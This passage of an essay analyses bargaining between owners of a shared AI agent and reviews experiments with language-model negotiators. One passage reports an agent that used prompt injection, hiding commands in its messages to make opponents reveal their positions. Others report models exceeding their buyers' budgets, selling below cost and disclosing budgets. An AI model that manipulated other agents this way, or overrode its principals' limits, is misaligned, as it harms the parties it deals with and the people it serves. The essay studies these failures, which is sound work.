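The power to make binding commitments can also make bargaining more likely to fail. In a research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If neither can check the other's commitment in time, both lock in their demands before anyone sees that the demands conflict.

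Recent experiments suggest that language models reach agreements more easily than they reach efficient or fair ones. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) had models negotiate as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks and counted a deal as efficient if it came within 5 per cent of the largest possible joint gain. Anthropic's Claude reached efficient deals 21.2 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 14.5 per cent. Claude's efficient deals were often lopsided, and for both models only about 8 per cent of deals were both efficient and evenly split. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers, people made concessions out of a sense of fairness, and Bayesian agents, programmed to maximise their gain, often refused offers. Despite these differences, their total gains could be similar.

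Telling agents to be fair seems to help. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), language models bargained over road space in 1,080 trials and agreed in 69.4 per cent of them. Settings with fairness among the objectives generally did better than those with two aggressive agents. But fairness can be interpreted in different ways. In 135 further trials, *Sharing the Road* (2026) found that when only one side was told to be fair, the effect depended on which side it was. An agent that knew about traffic safety could take fairness to mean allowing for different safety needs rather than simply giving way. This is a milder form of the problem Stastny and colleagues describe, between agents that can talk to each other.

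Kıbrıs describes a procedure for choosing the rule, a game devised by Eric van Damme in which each party names a bargaining rule. If the rules conflict, neither party may get more than its own rule gave it, and both rules are applied again to the outcomes that remain. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's. The parties still have to accept the procedure, and Bob might not, because he does better under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule.

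### Joint ownership instead of a race

Critch and Russell hope a shared agent that accounts for two nations' different beliefs could keep them from racing to build separate AI systems. They argue that a race would give both nations less time to make their systems safe, so everyone would lose.

The argument works only if some shared policy gives *both* sides more than they expect from racing. Suppose Alice and Bob can race for the cake, and each is 95 per cent sure of winning all of it. If the race itself uses up nothing of value, each expects 28.5 from racing. No policy on the frontier gives both of them that much, so they race.

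If racing reduces each owner's payoff, as losing time for safety work would, an even split, worth 20, is better than racing only when the reduction is more than 8.5. The bet on the colour, worth 27, is better than racing when the reduction is more than 1.5. As before, honouring the bet can prevent a race that an even split would not, but only because the owners disagree about something the machine can observe. If they disagree only about who would win the race, they may have nothing to bet on until after the race.

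The deal fails when each side expects to win, but a clear leader need not prevent it. If both owners think Alice would win with probability 0.95, the disagreement point is (28.5, 1.5) even if racing reduces neither payoff, and both prefer (29, 18).

Each nation's willingness to share depends on how much it believes it would lose in a race. Even if a race would hurt everyone, a government that thinks its engineers can work fast and safely has a high disagreement utility and no reason to share. Critch and Russell don't estimate what either side expects from a race, so their argument shows how joint ownership could replace one, but not that it would. Nations that would both gain from sharing could also fail to agree on a fair division.

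The disagreement point may also change during the negotiations. Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases where neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent, which isn't true of an arms race. If Alice can raise her fallback from 0 to 25 by working on her own system, Nash's solution gives her 2 more and Bob 9 less. Each side then has a reason to keep building while they negotiate, which joint ownership was meant to prevent.

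## False reports, broken agreements and negotiation between AI systems

A bargaining rule can only use the utilities and beliefs that the parties report. NRL avoids the problem of false reports by assuming that the owners have common knowledge of one another's priors. Without that knowledge, an owner may do better by lying. An owner may also accept a policy and then try to leave when it turns out badly.

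### Profiting from a false belief

Suppose Alice is really only 60 per cent sure that the cake is red, while Bob is still 90 per cent sure that it is green. Their starting weights are equal, and the robot has to take their word for what they believe. As before, it gives an owner the whole cake only if that owner's weight is more than twice the other's.

| Alice's claim | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice really expects | Bob expects |
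|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% red (true) | Her weight is 6 times Bob's: all to Alice | Bob's is 2.25 times hers: all to Bob | 18 | 27 |
| 50% red (false) | Her weight is 5 times Bob's: all to Alice | Bob's is 1.8 times hers: split | 26 | 18 |

If Alice reports honestly, she has three times the weight she needs to get all of a red cake, but slightly too little to get half of a green one. Claiming 50 per cent moves weight from the red case to the green one. She still gets all of a red cake and gains a 40 per cent chance of half a green one, which is worth 8 to her. Any claim between 20 and 55 per cent has the same effect.

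She could also be honest about the colour and lie about her tastes. If she says that half a cake is worth 25 to her instead of 20, the robot again gives her all of a red cake and splits a green one. Bob cannot tell afterwards whether she lied, because either colour is compatible with both 60 and 50 per cent.

The robot would have chosen the same policy if Alice had been honest and had a starting weight of 0.6, so the policy is still Pareto optimal under the owners' real beliefs. In effect, her lie raised her own weight without Bob's consent.

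Value is lost when both owners lie. In the original example, each owner is actually 90 per cent sure of a different colour. The table gives their true expected utilities, with Alice's first.

| | Bob says 90% green | Bob says 50% green |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice says 90% red** | (27, 27) | (18, 29) |
| **Alice says 50% red** | (29, 18) | (20, 20) |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner does better by claiming 50 per cent, whichever of these claims the other makes. But if both claim 50 per cent, the robot has no disagreement to bet on, so it splits the cake and each owner loses 7.

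Brown and Rogers (2008), in *Diverse Beliefs*, found a similar trap in a market. Their traders disagree about the average value of an asset and learn its actual value only after they have traded. The market price is a weighted average of the beliefs they profess, with weight p_j on trader j. If α_j is the trader's true belief and S the price that results when everyone feigns, the best belief to profess is

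(1 − p_j) · α_j + p_j · S

Suppose Alice thinks the asset is worth 10 on average, Bob thinks 6, and they are equally cautious. If both are honest, the price is 8. With convenient units for risk, Alice buys two units from Bob, and the trade is worth 2 to each of them. If both misreport their beliefs, Alice reports 9 and Bob reports 7. The price is still 8, but they trade only one unit, and the trade is worth 1.5 to each. If only Alice misreports, the trade is worth about 2.7 to her and 0.9 to Bob.

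Brown and Rogers prove that the traders never all gain when everyone feigns, and they report numerical examples in which all of them lose. They call the result Pareto efficient, but their proof derives a Nash equilibrium, and in the example above both traders would prefer honesty. By their formula, lying matters less when a trader has little influence on the price, because p_j is then near zero and the trader professes almost exactly what they believe. Two owners of one robot each have a great deal of influence, so lying would matter more between them.

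### The price of honest reports

In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. A robot that always splits the cake follows one such rule, because nobody has a reason to lie to it. But the owners then can't make the bet that both of them wanted.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some loss is unavoidable even in a simpler problem. A seller owns an item that a buyer may want. Each knows only their own value for it, and neither can be sure that the buyer's is higher. If honesty must be in both parties' interest, both must be willing to take part, and nobody outside subsidises them, no rule can make the item change hands exactly when the buyer values it more. When both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best rule lets them trade only if the buyer's value is higher by at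 least 0.25, and it captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

A rule under which people lie cannot do better than the best rule under which they report honestly. If people reach some outcome by lying in a predictable way, a mediator could collect honest reports, apply the same lies on their behalf and reach the same outcome. Any limit on what rules with honest reporting can achieve therefore applies to all rules.

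The theorem doesn't apply directly to the cake problem, because the owners have no money to exchange and can hide their beliefs as well as their values. But the 60 per cent example shows that NRL's formula does not reward honesty when the priors have to come from the principals' reports.

### Leaving after a lost bet

Even honest owners may not keep to the agreement. Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob expects to gain nothing from the robot. In the FrozenLake simulations, the losing principal's expected reward also eventually collapsed. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the benefits of their approach depend on principals "willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled".

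Suppose either owner could leave the bet and insist on an even split after seeing the colour. The loser always would, so they would always end up with the even split, and each owner would expect 20 instead of 27. Before the colour is known, the right to leave therefore makes both owners worse off, including the one who later uses it. If they can bind themselves to the bet, each expects 27 again, so binding commitment makes the ex ante Pareto-optimal policy attainable.

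Often an owner can leave but gets less by doing so. Suppose quitting after seeing the colour is worth 10 to the loser. The robot can keep the loser in by offering a lottery. When the cake is red, the robot splits it with probability ½ and otherwise gives it all to Alice. It does the same for Bob when the cake is green. Each owner then expects 23.5, which is the most the robot can give both equally when either can quit, but less than the 27 each could expect if both committed to staying.

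A deposit could replace the lottery. If each owner gives a third party something they value at more than 10, and gets it back only by staying, neither gains by leaving and they can keep the full bet. The owners need assets to deposit and a holder they both trust, which two rival governments may not have.

The owners can allow changes that everyone accepts. As long as both weights are above zero, an NRL policy remains Pareto optimal after every history, judged by the owners' updated beliefs. If another plan from that point on were better for one owner and no worse for the other, it would have a higher weighted sum, and the agent would already have chosen it. Requiring unanimous consent for changes therefore does no harm. A complete ban could harm the owners if they learn something outside their models, or if one of them later finds something to trade, such as the diamond in Turner's example.

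Setting a floor on the weights gives up Pareto optimality and allows only coarse adjustments here. Bob's weight after a red cake is 0.1. Raising it to 0.3 makes no difference, because Alice's is still more than twice as large. A floor above 1/3 makes the robot split every cake, which protects the loser and removes any reason to lie, but also cancels the bet. Guaranteeing a minimum *utility*, as the lottery does, allows finer adjustments.

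### When the parties are AI systems

Some of these problems may be easier for software than for people. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe meeting assistants that read each other's code. They assume that each program can condition its offers on the other program and is bound by its own clauses. Critch and Russell call for bargaining models in which the parties are partly transparent to each other. If Bob could run Alice's system on a list of questions, he would not have to take her word for the probability it assigns to red.

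The engineer Wei Dai argued in a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong that AI systems may be able to coordinate much more easily than people, for example by merging into one agent that combines their utility functions. Critch and Russell's theorem limits how they can merge. If the systems have different priors, a successor with one averaged prior and a fixed sum of utilities would give up bets that both predecessors want. To satisfy both, the successor has to keep both priors and both utility functions, and let the weights on the utility functions shift over time.

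Such a merger would also address the risk that a party withdraws from the agreement. The successor optimises a single POMDP, so it has no reason to abandon its own plan, and the predecessors cannot withdraw once they have handed over their resources and shut down. But any people they acted for would still be there and might try to take control back.

Other assumptions remain hard to satisfy. An AI system built from a neural network has no table of utilities to read, and its behaviour does not determine the scale of those utilities. Inspection also does not stop an owner from preparing the system beforehand. For example, Alice could build one that really does assign red a probability of 50 per cent. Bob would then read its code, find that its report was honest, and still lose 9.

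In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models bargain over supply contracts and told both sides how patient each was supposed to be. Among the factors that the experiment varied, announced patience accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how the agents divided the gains. The best patience setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. The patience a firm announces through its agent need not match its real cost of delay.

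A party must also prove that it runs the program it disclosed, because it could show a cooperative program and deploy another. If the parties built the successor together, with each side watching, they would know which program it runs. Each side would still have to show that it had handed over everything and kept no second system in reserve.

### How close language models come to the frontier

The agents in recent experiments negotiate by exchanging messages and offers until one side accepts or gives up. These experiments measure how much of the possible joint gain the agents find when each serves a different principal. They do not test NRL, because the agents do not compute shared weights, adjust them to observations or hand control to a joint policy.

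Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, ran 160 negotiations between agents over job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues with five possible settings per issue, and each side had its own hidden table of points. Each scenario had only 3,125 possible agreements, so the researchers could calculate the whole Pareto frontier. The agents reached a deal in 154 negotiations (96.2 per cent), but only one deal was Pareto optimal, and on average the deals lost 20.5 per cent of the available joint value.

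In every negotiation, one issue had a setting that was best for both sides, but the agents missed it in 76.6 per cent of deals. Picking at random among the agreements acceptable to both sides would have missed that setting about as often and lost 24.1 per cent of the joint value, so the agents gained little by talking.

The agents identified the other side's top priority only about half the time. Lying was not the main cause of the loss, which was 19.5 per cent when the agents were told to be truthful about their priorities and 21.6 per cent when they were allowed to mislead, a difference that could be due to chance.

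To find out why, Li and colleagues showed a model finished transcripts and changed only the model's own table of points. The model correctly identified the other party's top priority 66.6 per cent of the time when its own priorities matched that party's and 51.6 per cent when they were reversed, so its answers partly reflected its own preferences. This bias would make it harder for an agent to infer its principals' utilities from ordinary conversation, but Li and colleagues put these questions to only one model.

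Liang and Xu's agents did much better than Li and colleagues'. In 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which only the buyer knew the level of demand, the agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gains before counting delay. They had the formulas for both sides' profits, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. However, they took almost three rounds on average, against 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, and lost between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gains to this delay under the experiment's discount factors.

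### What a better agent is worth

The largest of these studies, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025), ran every agent on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Its 253 participants, from more than 50 countries, wrote the agents' instructions. Every agent negotiated with every other in three scenarios: buying a chair, renting a home and agreeing on terms for a job. This produced about 120,000 negotiations, and a later version of the study, which Liang and Xu cite, had 182,812.

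Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals. In the two scenarios with several issues to trade, this earned them more points overall, although they claimed less in each deal. Dominant agents claimed more in each deal but reduced the joint total. The best agent overall analysed both sides' priorities before it began negotiating and kept that analysis hidden from its opponent. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and created more joint value than 99 per cent of agents.

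The agent that claimed the most value for itself cheated by using prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Opponents rated it among the worst 4 per cent to deal with. If other parties can manipulate an agent in this way, its principal doesn't control what the agent discloses, whether or not the principal wants to be honest.

Other studies gave the two sides different models. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. They compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, with deals in which one side used GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents traded in four versions of the market.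 In two, everyone had Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees then exchanged the goods from one all-Opus market, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

| | Stronger and weaker model | Loss to a seller with the weaker model | Loss to a buyer with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1; GPT-3.5 and two Qwen2.5 models | Price 7 to 14% lower | Price 1 to 2% higher |
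| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5; Claude Haiku 4.5 | $2.68 less per item | $2.45 more per item |

These differences are about an eighth of the average price in Anthropic's markets, which was $20.05. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice the disadvantage. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

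Zhu and colleagues' percentages refer to the price, so a seller's profit would fall by a larger proportion. The researchers also found that some agents broke their instructions. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its buyer's budget in 11.8 per cent of cases and sold below cost in 7.9 per cent. Several models revealed their budget when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the list price. Among Liang and Xu's models, the weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 per cent and the strongest group in none.

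A more capable model doesn't always get the larger share. When Liang and Xu replaced the buyer GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share of the gains fell only from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. The pattern was less regular between models from different companies. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to other companies' models.

Specific habits can matter more than general ability. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, ran 1,049 negotiations among fifteen agents. In each, one agent tried to persuade another to give up part of $100. The holder's identity explained 47 per cent of the variation in how much it gave away, and the asker's identity explained 2 per cent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 per cent. The holders that refused the first request lost the least. Training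 a small model to imitate two agents that never lost money cut its losses from 95 per cent to 1 per cent.

Purpose-built negotiating programs can also outperform language models. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with such programs in a simulated freight market. One of the two strongest programs maximised an expected value over possible prices, and the other had learned to imitate good offers. In 36 comparisons with these two, the language models did significantly worse in 32 and never did significantly better. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, and one failed mainly because it ran out of time on a single workstation, so the result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

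### A mediator that hears both sides

The experiment closest to a shared agent used a language model as a mediator. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) asked pairs of people to negotiate the sale of a web address. In half the experiment, once a pair had agreed, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person in confidence and proposed a new deal. The new deal replaced the old one only if both people accepted it.

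People adopted the new deal 87 per cent of the time. They also rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than pairs without a mediator did. The mediator rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. Earlier software based on the same idea was much less successful. In one study that Yang and Nyarko review, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it, perhaps because they had to reopen the negotiation themselves.

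Agreeing on terms before sharing private information makes honesty safer. A buyer with a launch date to meet hides it while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, revealing the date cannot raise it unless the buyer agrees.

We can apply the same procedure to the cake. Suppose Alice is 60 per cent sure the cake is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it is green. They first agree on an even split, then privately tell the robot their beliefs. The robot could propose giving Alice the whole cake if it is red and, if it is green, either splitting it or giving it all to Bob, with equal probability. Alice would expect 22 and Bob 22.5, so both would accept. Neither risks falling below 20 by being honest. But each can still misreport their beliefs slightly to get more of the improvement, and owners who expect a second stage may bargain harder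 over the first deal, since it becomes the disagreement point for the next.
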